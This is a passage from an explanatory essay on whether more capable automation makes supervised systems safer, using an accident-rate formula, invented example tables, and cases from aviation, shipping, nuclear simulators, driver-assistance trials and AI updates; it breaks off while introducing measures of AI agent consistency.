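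Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from heart surgery. A hospital's new monitoring system made it hard to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so the staff invented an elaborate routine for setting it up before each operation. This gave them the screen they needed, which they came to call the "normal" screen. The system worked because the staff used it in a way its designers had not planned. Hollnagel and Dekker add that in unusual situations, breaking a rule can be safer than following it.

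Their paper is an argument from earlier studies and contains no new data. It is convincing on the main point, because nobody can write a procedure for a failure that nobody has foreseen. The crew who saved a 737 MAX the day before the Lion Air crash did not know that MCAS existed. But variability helps only when a person understands enough to improvise well. On Flight 447, the monitoring copilot switched his colleague's display to another source of speed data on his own initiative and accidentally prolonged the false reading. In a test, an assessor should judge an improvisation by what happened to the aircraft or the plant, because checking whether it followed the manual cannot show whether it was good or bad.

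They advise asking operators which obstacles the system creates and why they work as they do. This takes little effort, and it may reveal that a valuable skill exists only because the equipment is bad.

### Measuring readiness

Licences and flying hours are weak evidence that a supervisor is ready. The crew of Flight 447 held every qualification they needed, and official inspections of Air France had not detected the copilots' weakness in manual flying. Records can also be false. In September 2026 the FAA said it would end the exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two, partly because it had found improper checks and falsified records (*FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*, National Law Review, 2026).

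The 747 experiment is a better model. An assessor can adapt it as follows:

1. Pick a failure that the person has not rehearsed, and stage it where it would be hardest to handle. For an airliner that includes cruising altitude.
2. As when testing detection, give no warning, and switch off the alert too. Use different failures for different people, because colleagues talk.
3. Run the test shortly before the next scheduled training. A test on the day after a course measures what the person has learned, when the question is how much survives the gap.
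4. Score each step separately: whether the person noticed, checked another source, identified the fault and kept control, and how long each took.

The separate scores matter because a single pass mark can hide the weakness. In the airspeed test, every pilot noticed the problem and all but one diagnosed it, yet half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. An airline that scored only diagnosis would have passed nearly everyone. The separate scores also show what to fix. Pilots who diagnose well but handle the aircraft badly need time at the controls, and those who handle it well but follow a false instrument need practice in cross-checking. If most pilots fail at the same step, the problem is more likely the display than the pilots.

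A refinery can run the same test in its training simulator. The assessor freezes one tank's level sensor, disables its alarm, and watches whether the operator compares the reading with the flows in and out before the tank overflows.

Private motorists never take such a test, and carmakers cannot require them to practise. Carmakers should therefore use untrained volunteers when they measure takeovers before a model goes on sale.

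## Working out whether more capable automation makes the whole safer

An assessor can estimate the accident rate of the supervisor and automation together by combining the automation's failure rate with the supervisor's chances of noticing a failure, having time to respond and responding correctly. This rate can rise when the automation improves, because the supervisor may get worse at catching failures by enough to outweigh the drop in failures.

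### The accident-rate formula

The formula counts only failures that would cause an accident if nobody intervened:

accident rate = failure rate × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that the supervisor catches the failure. It is the product of three chances, each estimated for cases in which the previous step succeeded. If 95 per cent of drivers notice a certain failure, 90 per cent of those have time to respond, and 95 per cent of those respond correctly, then *p* is about 81 per cent. Drivers would fail to catch nearly one failure in five, even though each step succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time.

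Koopman and Osyk's *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses the same product for test cars with a safety driver. It asks companies to show that the driver is alert and handles failures adequately, and that the car's pattern of failures is one a person can supervise.

The table applies the formula to five successive versions of a driving system. All the numbers are invented.

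| Version | One failure per | Supervisor catches | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 99.8% | 50,000 hours |
| 2 | 1,000 hours | 99% | 100,000 hours |
| 3 | 10,000 hours | 20% | 12,500 hours |
| 4 | 100,000 hours | 10% | 111,000 hours |
| 5 | 1,000,000 hours | 5% | 1,050,000 hours |

Version 3 fails a tenth as often as version 2 but has eight times as many accidents, because its supervisor misses 80 per cent of failures instead of 1 per cent. It takes another tenfold improvement, in version 4, to return to roughly version 2's accident rate.

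The result depends heavily on what share of version 2's failures the supervisor caught. If it had been only 90 per cent, version 2 would have had one accident per 10,000 hours, and version 3 would have been slightly safer.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the new version fails *k* times less often than the old one, and the supervisor's chance of catching a failure changes from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The two versions are equally safe when the share of failures the supervisor misses has also grown *k* times. The new version is therefore safer if

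*p*₂ > 1 − *k*(1 − *p*₁)

The next table gives the share of failures that the supervisor of the new version has to exceed.

| Caught before | Failures halved | Failures cut to a tenth | Failures cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | No supervisor needed |
| 90% | 80% | 0% | No supervisor needed |

The better a supervisor is at catching failures, the less their performance can decline before an improvement in the automation makes the whole system less safe. If the automation fails a tenth as often, a supervisor who used to catch 99.9 per cent of failures must still catch more than 99 per cent for the system to become safer. A supervisor who used to catch 90 per cent could miss nearly all of them, and the system would still be slightly safer than before.

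The formula leaves out harm that supervisors cause by intervening when they should not. A driver might swerve to avoid a lorry that the car was already braking for. Such mistakes can happen even when the automation is working perfectly, so they matter more as automation failures become rare. An assessor who expects them should add their rate to the total.

Failures of different kinds also need separate calculations, because a supervisor may catch nearly all of one kind and few of another. Of the two invented lane-keeping systems, A drifts unpredictably ten times and B stops at roadworks fifty times. If A's driver catches nine drifts in ten, B is safer if its driver catches more than 98 per cent of the stops. That should be achievable, since B's driver knows when each stop is coming. Predictability can therefore make up for a fivefold difference in reliability, if it raises *p* that far.

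### Opening new kinds of road

More capable automation can raise or lower the total risk. If a new version can handle stationary cars on motorways where people already use the system, its failure rate on those roads falls. If the manufacturer uses the extra capability to extend the system to city streets, people use it for more hours, and it fails there in ways they have never seen.

A hypothetical fleet has 100,000 cars, each driven for 100 hours a year on motorways and 300 in cities. On motorways the automated system fails once per 1,000 hours and drivers catch 99 per cent of the failures, which leaves 100 accidents a year. In cities people drive by hand and have one accident per 50,000 hours, or 600 a year.

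The manufacturer then lets drivers use the system on city streets. It fails there once per 500 hours, so the fleet has 60,000 failures a year, and drivers who do not yet know what to expect miss 2 per cent of them.

| | Motorway accidents | City accidents | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| System works on motorways only | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Cities added, failures unfamiliar | 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
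| Cities added, failures familiar | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Accidents nearly double, although the system is more capable and no worse on motorways. The last row assumes that drivers eventually learn how the system fails in cities and miss only 0.5 per cent of those failures. Under that assumption, the expansion saves lives. But drivers would have to learn on public roads, and they would have to start again if a software update changed how the system fails.

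Watching the car drive in the city could also make people supervise it less carefully on the motorway. A driver who has seen it handle roundabouts may stop worrying about a straight road. If drivers caught 98 per cent of failures on the motorway instead of 99, accidents there would double to 200.

A manufacturer that reports one failure rate for all roads hides most of this. In the example, the average worsens from one failure per 1,000 hours to one per 571, even though nothing has changed on the motorway. Allowing the system on very easy roads would improve the average, which would be just as misleading. The assessor should ask for hours, failures and catches on each type of road.

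### The automation conundrum

The fall in *p* from 99 to 20 per cent was an assumption, but the engineer Mica Endsley, who has studied operators' awareness since the 1980s, argues that we should expect some such fall. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) she describes an *automation conundrum*, in which operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) reports her conclusion that this will undermine safety in many applications for as long as people have to oversee the automation.

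The earlier evidence on complacency and fading skills gives good reason to believe her. But the conundrum implies only that *p* falls, not by how much, and accidents increase only if *p* falls below the break-even point.

### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis of what happens as automation takes over more of a task. They call the amount it takes over the *degree of automation*. The degree rises when the automation handles more of the four stages from gathering information to carrying out an action, or handles any stage more completely. They were testing the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In a later defence of the idea, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain that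 a higher degree should help while the automation works and hurt more when it fails.

The results fitted this pattern. The researchers used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. Routine performance improved with the degree of automation in the 16 experiments that measured it (+0.51). In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down, performance got worse with more automation (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline (−0.29).

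The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although few of them measured such performance. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps a person aware of the situation. They found no degree of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks, and advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

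An assessor cannot put these correlations into the accident-rate formula. Few of the original experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions by whether one did significantly better than another. A correlation of −0.34 means that people tended to do worse, but they could have missed one more failure per hundred or fifty more. The participants in all but four experiments were students.

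The meta-analysis also tested only part of Endsley's claim. It compared automation that did more with automation that did less. Versions 2 and 3 in the first table do the same job, but version 3 fails less often, and the meta-analysis did not test that difference. Evidence about reliability has to come from other experiments, such as the one in which only about half the participants noticed a single failure.

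### Crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on professionals. Licensed operating crews worked in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant at four degrees of automation, from fully manual upwards, with a computer system that helped them follow procedures. While they tested the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open, and they had to close another valve to block it. The problem mattered again later in the run, when the reactor shut down automatically.

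The crews' awareness of the situation increased with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how well they handled the failure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning had reached a similar view in an earlier presentation. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) described another experiment with automated procedures, in which routine work became more efficient and the handling of failures did not get worse. They also re-examined a 2009 study in which automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, looking for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They did not find the drop in performance they expected.

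Wickens and his colleagues objected to the 2020 experiment on several grounds. Only eight crews took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It did not measure routine performance, and the lumberjack effect is a contrast between routine performance and performance after a failure. The awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. In their own ratings, the operators did report more trouble staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation, which supports the lumberjack effect.

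Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They answered the complaint about their small sample by adding data from two more test scenarios, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. This deals reasonably well with the sample size, but not with the objection that matters most for the accident-rate formula, which is that the valve failed, not the automation.

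In the formula, *p* is the chance of catching the automation's own failures. The procedure system in the simulator worked correctly. When the valve stuck, the system could not go on to the next step, which gave the crew a sign that something was wrong. A driver whose car silently fails to detect a lorry gets no such sign. The experiment is good evidence that automation can help a trained crew handle plant faults, but it provides little evidence about whether the same crew would notice a wrong instruction from the procedure system.

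Wickens and his colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. Motorists, however, usually supervise alone, with little training and a phone within reach, so they are more like the laboratory participants than like a control-room crew. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who took up other tasks while using automation had poorer awareness than people driving by hand.

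Even for motorists, the evidence is mixed. Some earlier studies described in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) found a marked increase in glances away from the road under partial automation, but others did not. As driving automation improves, *p* probably falls, but nobody can say in general by how much. An assessor should therefore measure *p* again for each new version.

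### The case for more capability

The best argument for improving automation comes from the formula. A supervisor can at most miss every failure, so apart from accidents caused by mistaken interventions, the accident rate can never be higher than the failure rate. Once the new automation fails less often than the old system had accidents under supervision, the new system is safer even if its supervisor never intervenes.

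If the supervisor used to catch a fraction *p*₁ of failures, the automation must become 1 ÷ (1 − *p*₁) times as reliable to guarantee that the whole is no less safe, even if the supervisor now catches none. That means 100 times as reliable if the supervisor used to catch 99 per cent of failures, but only twice as reliable if the supervisor caught half.

Evidence that people are poor supervisors therefore both supports better automation and casts doubt on it. Half the drivers in the simulated convoy failed to take over when their car closed in on the one in front. If people on real roads were that bad, halving the number of automation failures could not increase the number they missed, even if they became completely inattentive. The automation conundrum is most harmful where supervisors start out good and then become less attentive.

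The Tesla owners studied at MIT may be an example. They handled about 95 per cent of tricky situations in time. If that was their *p*, and it is probably an overestimate, Autopilot would have to become 20 times more reliable before their attention stopped mattering. Until then, whether the whole became safer would depend on how quickly they relaxed.

Delay also causes deaths. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) cites modelling by Kalra and Groves in which automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton oppose partial automation but concede that this argument has some statistical merit. They question whether such models account for the ways automation makes people perform worse.

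For a car with no supervisor, there is little doubt that better software makes the whole safer, because no supervisor's performance can decline. For a partly automated car, a claim of "slightly safer" has to cover the car and driver together, and a manufacturer cannot establish that by showing that the software has improved. The argument for capability is correct about large improvements in reliability, but it doesn't justify releasing every small improvement as it comes, and it gives no support to allowing the system on new roads where it fails more often.

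### Google's motorway trial

Google ran into this problem early. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project, describes a trial that began in autumn 2012, in which employees from outside the team borrowed self-driving Lexus cars for their commute. They drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the automation. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

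The volunteers all said that the cars had made commuting less stressful and tiring, and one woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But although they had promised to pay attention, they did not. One man turned round while his car was travelling at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, showed journalists some of the recordings in 2017. In *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, Dave (2017) reported that the recordings showed people napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones at up to 56 mph. Krafcik said that the company dropped the feature a couple of days after the napping incident. Dave dates the filming to 2013, so the trial may have continued into that year.

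Google had thought about ways to keep drivers engaged, but it decided to build cars that would need no human help. It also wanted to serve people who cannot drive. Krafcik's explanation, quoted in Trusted Reviews, was close to Endsley's. He said that better assistance makes drivers more likely to fall asleep, and that a driver who is then asked to take over doesn't know what is happening on the road.

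These are anecdotes from a company with a commercial interest in fully driverless cars. They include no count of how many volunteers looked away and no failure that a volunteer missed, so they are not enough to estimate *p*. They are still hard to dismiss, because some volunteers stopped watching within weeks. The volunteers had made a written promise to their employer and knew they were on film, so they had more reason to keep watching than customers would have had.

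### What a designer can do instead

A designer who finds that an improvement would fail the break-even test has several alternatives to releasing it anyway.

Young and Stanton would leave the person in control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then hand everything over in one step, which they call the "cliff-edge" principle. Until then, they would use the sensors built for automation to inform the driver. A car with the radar for adaptive cruise control could show drivers how fast they are closing on the car ahead, which people judge badly, and leave the braking to them. Young and Stanton would still automate tasks that need little conscious thought or are beyond human ability, such as stability control.

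Following their principle means giving up the lower workload that Google's volunteers had, and it requires perfect automation, which is stricter than necessary. The formula implies that a machine can replace the supervised system once it fails less often than that system has accidents. But the advice to automate information before action is consistent with the meta-analysis, in which the trouble was worst once the automation began choosing what to do.

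**The automation can guard a human driver.** The person drives and the machine intervenes at the last moment, as automatic emergency braking does. The formula still works with the roles reversed, so the accident rate is the driver's rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the automation fails to prevent. If a driver would have one accident per 50,000 hours unaided and the automation prevents 40 per cent of them, the rate falls to one per 83,000 hours.

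Even a mediocre guard helps, and improving it does not deprive the driver of practice, because the driver is still driving. Some people may take more risks once they feel protected, which would cancel part of the gain. Young and Stanton mention this possibility for systems that help drivers see better. The guard can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't, as MCAS did, so the designer has to count its false interventions too.

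The manufacturer can **restrict the domain** by switching the system off in the places that contribute most to the accident total. In the invented fleet, suppose that two-thirds of the city failures happen at complicated junctions, where people driving by hand would have 100 of their 600 city accidents. If drivers handle those junctions themselves, accidents caused by system failures in the city fall from 1,200 to 400, and the drivers have 100 at the junctions. The fleet's total falls from 1,300 to 600, which is better than the 700 it had before the system was allowed on city streets.

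Excluding junctions works only if the system stops reliably at the boundary and the driver knows where the boundary is. It also means more takeovers, though at places the driver can anticipate. Where a street has so many junctions that drivers would be switching the system on and off all day, the manufacturer would do better to exclude the whole street.

**Removing the supervisor** leaves nobody to catch failures, so *p* is zero and the accident rate equals the failure rate. To match version 2 in the first table, a driverless car could have no more than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and it would have to stop safely by itself when it could not continue. To achieve this, companies usually restrict the domain as well. Waymo's trial taxi service around Phoenix in 2017 kept to well-mapped roads where it had tested extensively.

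A car designed to run without a supervisor still needs a person ready to take over while it is being developed. As prototypes improve, they pass through the same dangerous middle stage as version 3, when failures are too rare to keep an operator alert but too common to ignore. Uber cut the number of operators in each car before the Tempe crash, but a company developing such cars should expect to need more operators as its prototypes improve, and to watch those operators more closely.

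## Making failures predictable

A designer can reduce accidents without making the automation fail less often, if the supervisor can tell where it will fail. Suppose a system fails once per 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches only 20 per cent of the failures. The designer then arranges for half the failures to happen at places the supervisor knows, and the supervisor catches 95 per cent of those. Applying the accident-rate formula to each half gives these invented figures for a million hours of use:

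| | Failures | Caught | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: all failures unpredictable | 1,000 | 20% | 800 |
| After: failures at known places | 500 | 95% | 25 |
| After: failures elsewhere | 500 | 20% | 400 |

Accidents fall by 47 per cent, from 800 to 425, even though the system is no more capable and fails just as often. To get the same result by improving reliability alone, the designer would have to prevent nearly half the failures without the supervisor becoming less alert.

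The supervisor may relax between the known places. Even if they then catch no failures elsewhere, the total is 525 accidents, still a third fewer than before. A good supervisor who relaxes, however, can end up with more accidents. One who catches 99 per cent of all failures has 10 accidents in a million hours. If they improve to 99.9 per cent at the known places but slip to 90 per cent elsewhere, the total rises to about 50. Predictability therefore helps most where supervision is poor, and an assessor has to measure detection both at the known places and elsewhere.

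### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

These figures assume that the supervisor really expects the failure, not just that the manufacturer has described it somewhere. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether instructions and reminders can create that expectation. They recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. Each supervised a Volvo that drove itself round a test track for 30 minutes behind another car, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. The car in front then swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

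| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Supervise a car designed to drive the whole route itself | None | The car braked by itself. Six drivers steered, only one of them before it braked |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | For looking away | The car did not brake. Five drivers hit the bag |
| 3 | 60 | Half-hour class with videos, which said that the car does not detect objects on the road | For looking away, and for half the drivers also for letting go of the wheel | The car did not brake. Sixteen drivers hit the bag or the inflatable car |

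In the two experiments where drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, 21 of 76 (28 per cent) hit it. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 19 and 39 per cent.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road more of the time, as intended. In the first experiment, 11 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the second, nobody looked away for that long. Shortly before the obstacle appeared, drivers with reminders were looking ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for those without. But having to hold the wheel made no detectable difference to how many drivers crashed. In the third experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, as did seven of the 30 who didn't.

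All five drivers who crashed in the second experiment, and ten of the 16 who crashed in the third, had looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. The other six had glanced away at some point in that time, so Victor and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe all 21 as crashing with their eyes on the obstacle.

Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it would not. In the third experiment, the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, keeping its lane and slowing whenever the car in front did. One driver in the second experiment had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go round the bag. At 70 km/h, with three seconds to go, a driver can stop only if the brakes are fully on within about 1.8 seconds. A driver who waits to see what the car will do soon loses the chance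 to stop. A reminder corrects where a person is looking, so it could not help these drivers, who were already looking at the bag.

An actual failure did not correct the expectation either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing about it. The drift may have taught the others something about the steering, but 15 minutes later, five drivers still expected the car to avoid a bag.

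Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed videos of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every step, from looking surprised to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had just hit a bag had a reason to say that the car should have handled it. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. That evidence comes from video, so it doesn't depend on what drivers said afterwards. Overtrust may well have caused both the inattention and the late reactions.

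The 28 per cent is not an estimate for real motorways, because the drivers worked for the manufacturer, test staff were in the car, and some drivers thought that hitting the target would probably not be dangerous. The experiments are still strong evidence against relying on instructions, because these drivers had received much better information than most motorists get, and certainly better than BlueCruise drivers got about stationary cars. A manufacturer might do better by letting drivers watch the car fail to brake for a soft target. Victor and colleagues did not test that, and their drift event suggests that each important kind of failure would need its own demonstration.

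### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Experience also misleads a supervisor when the automation changes how it works without making the change obvious. The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, and doesn't account for sideways drift from wind and current. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes the grounding that followed.

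The receiver chirped briefly and displayed "DR" on its small screen. It kept sending positions to the autopilot in the usual format, and the autopilot did not check whether they still came from satellites. The ship's alarm for bad positions compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both positions were now calculated from the same speed and heading, so they matched.

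The officers plotted the ship's position regularly, using the receiver's figures. A separate radio-navigation set on the bridge showed the true position, but they did not compare it with the receiver's. About 34 hours after the cable came loose, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course. The error had grown by only about half a mile an hour, so the ship never did anything visibly odd.

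The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, along with their training and the design of the equipment. The officers could have checked more, but losing satellites is a foreseeable failure for a satellite receiver, and its designers had provided for it. They made the failure hard to predict by displaying the substitute data almost exactly like satellite data.

### Asiana flight 214

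On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. No equipment on the aircraft had failed, but the pilots had lost track of the automation's *mode*, meaning which of several sets of rules it was following. Researchers call this *mode confusion*.

In outline, the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes an aircraft that was too high on its approach. The pilot flying selected a mode that he expected to help it descend. Because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, the autopilot began to climb and the automatic throttle added power. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, this put the automatic throttle into "hold", in which it stayed switched on but no longer controlled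 the speed.

The pilot believed that the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. In most situations it would have, because the 777's throttle could turn itself on and add power at low speed, but that protection did not work in hold mode. The speed fell from the intended 137 knots to about 103. The cockpit display showed the word "HOLD", and all the pilots could see the airspeed, but they did not react until the aircraft was too low to recover.

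The NTSB mainly blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It also listed the complexity of the automation, and the way Boeing and Asiana explained it, as contributing factors. The throttle worked as designed, so an engineer with the design documents could have predicted everything it did. The pilot could not, because he relied on a simpler rule that had worked until then. Similarly, the Volvo drivers had seen their car brake for the vehicle ahead and assumed it braked for obstacles.

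### Five design measures

**Enforcing the limits of the operational design domain** replaces failures at scattered places with a handover at a boundary. A lane-keeping system that copes badly with roadworks can disable itself there, as the invented system B does. A limit is easy to enforce when it is a line on a map, but much harder when it is a certain thickness of fog, because the system has to measure the fog that is impairing its sensors.

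Some failures will still happen inside the domain, but a designer can at least make them obvious. On the Royal Majesty, the receiver could have stopped sending positions, or the autopilot could have refused any that did not come from satellites and sounded an alarm until an officer responded. Either would have been a nuisance each time the signal dropped for a few seconds. A sensible compromise is to keep using the substitute positions but make them look and sound different the whole time, since an officer who came on watch the next day could not have heard a chirp from the day before. The alarm should also compare sources that can fail separately. Comparing the positions with those from the radio-navigation set would have revealed the error within hours.

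Fewer modes mean fewer rules for the supervisor to remember. Exceptions are especially dangerous when they remove a protection, because people seldom need the protection and so rarely learn when it is missing. If low-speed protection had worked in every mode of the 777's throttle, the pilot's simple rule would have been true. If removing a mode would take away something pilots find useful, the designer can instead keep the same protections in every mode.

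A system can also **display its uncertainty**. The Royal Majesty's chart could have drawn a circle around the ship's plotted position and widened it for every hour without a satellite signal. If the circle had grown by half a mile an hour, it would have reached the shoals about when the ship did. Long before then, it would have given the officers a reason to check their position another way. Such a display is only as good as the system's estimate of its own error, and it competes for attention with everything else on the bridge.

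The last measure is **early warning**. A warning that arrives with the failure makes it obvious, but only an earlier one makes it predictable. To give an earlier warning, the system has to predict the failure rather than just detect it, which is simple for roadworks marked on a map but impossible for a rubbish bag hidden behind another car.

### Showing drivers what the car detects

A car cannot warn its driver about a pedestrian it has failed to detect, but a display of everything it has detected might let the driver spot the omission. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator. A windscreen overlay showed one group coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected. A second group saw a green line marking the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half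 by night.

Every driver met six silent failures in one drive, meaning the car gave no alert. The hazard was in plain view in three, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and hidden at first in the other three, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Drivers with an overlay could notice that a box was missing, or that the green line ran straight through the hazard.

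Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no overlay, where the average was 5.2. They also rated it higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path, perhaps because two overlays were too much to take in. Showing the planned path increased drivers' trust in the car by about 16 points on its own and 21 with the boxes, where the average was 46.

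Drivers took over successfully in about 85 per cent of the events. After allowing for drivers' awareness, the researchers detected no direct effect of the displays on takeover success. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. That may be right, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably remember having been alert. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate direct effect.

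Darkness and hidden hazards had much clearer effects than the displays did. Drivers took over about a second earlier when the hazard was in plain view, and about 0.6 seconds later at night. According to the paper's discussion, drivers were more aware at night, but its statistics show the opposite, which fits the slower takeovers better.

For a designer, the boxes look more promising than the planned path. More trust is a doubtful benefit when a car is about to fail to detect a pedestrian, since the Volvo drivers who crashed were the trusting ones. The boxes still need a harder test, because the drivers who tested them had practised on a silent failure and then met one every few minutes. A motorist would have to notice one missing box after months in which every box was there.

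### Tesla's warnings of poor visibility

Several of these measures depend on the system detecting its own limits. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does this well enough. FSD is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras. Sun glare, fog and airborne dust can blind them, and Tesla's software is supposed to detect this and alert the driver.

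The investigation began in October 2024, after a Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the nine crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In each crash, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla improved the detection software after the fatal crash, but the analysis indicated that the improvement would have affected only three of the nine.

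An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall, and by late July 2026 it had done neither. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the US site Electrek, describes 24 information requests that NHTSA sent Tesla on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August. One concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and radar works much better than cameras in fog. NHTSA is also looking into a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, which made the failure less obvious.

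Nobody can work out from nine crashes how often the warning fails, because there is no published figure for how often it came in time. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes, since gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. A driver can see fog but not how much of the road the cameras can no longer detect, and it is natural to assume that they are working well enough when no warning appears.

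An unreliable warning can therefore be worse than none. Suppose fog dangerously blinds a car's cameras 100 times. If the car never gives warnings, its drivers judge the fog for themselves and catch 90 of the failures, which leaves 10 accidents. Now the manufacturer adds a warning that comes in time on 60 of the 100 occasions. Drivers catch 95 per cent of those 60, but on the other 40 they rely on the warning and catch only half. There are now 23 accidents, 3 after a timely warning and 20 without one. On these invented figures, the warning has to come in time on at least 89 occasions to reduce accidents. A manufacturer should know the equivalent figure for its own system. If the warning falls short of it, a simple rule against using the feature in fog would be safer.

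### Updates that break expectations

Drivers who have learned a system's weak points may have to start again after a software update. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people play a game in which they sorted objects with advice from an AI and gradually learned when the advice was wrong. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate one. If the new AI made mistakes in cases that the old one had got right, the person and the AI together could do worse than before the update.

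Bansal and colleagues measured this with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the new one in 95. The new version fixes all 10 of the old mistakes but makes 5 new ones, so its compatibility is 85 ÷ 90, or 94 per cent. If users caught 95 per cent of the old mistakes because they knew where to look, they missed one mistake in every 200 cases. If they catch 20 per cent of the new ones, they miss four in every 100 cases, eight times as many as before, even though the update halved the number of errors.

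As a remedy, the researchers proposed penalizing the new version during training for each mistake that the old version did not make. On three sets of real data, about matters such as credit risk, this often made the new version much more compatible with the old one, with only a small loss of accuracy. Their players were sorting objects on a screen for small payments, so the size of the effect may not carry over to drivers or pilots. The compatibility score is still easy to use in other settings. A carmaker, for example, can run the old and new software on the same recorded journeys, list every situation that the update has made worse, and withhold the update or teach drivers the new weak points.

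### Measuring predictability in AI agents

People now also supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as changing a booking or searching the web. These supervisors have the same difficulty knowing which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues offer formulas for two parts of this problem.

The first formula measures *consistency*. The researchers ran each of *T* tasks five times and calculated *p*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at that task:

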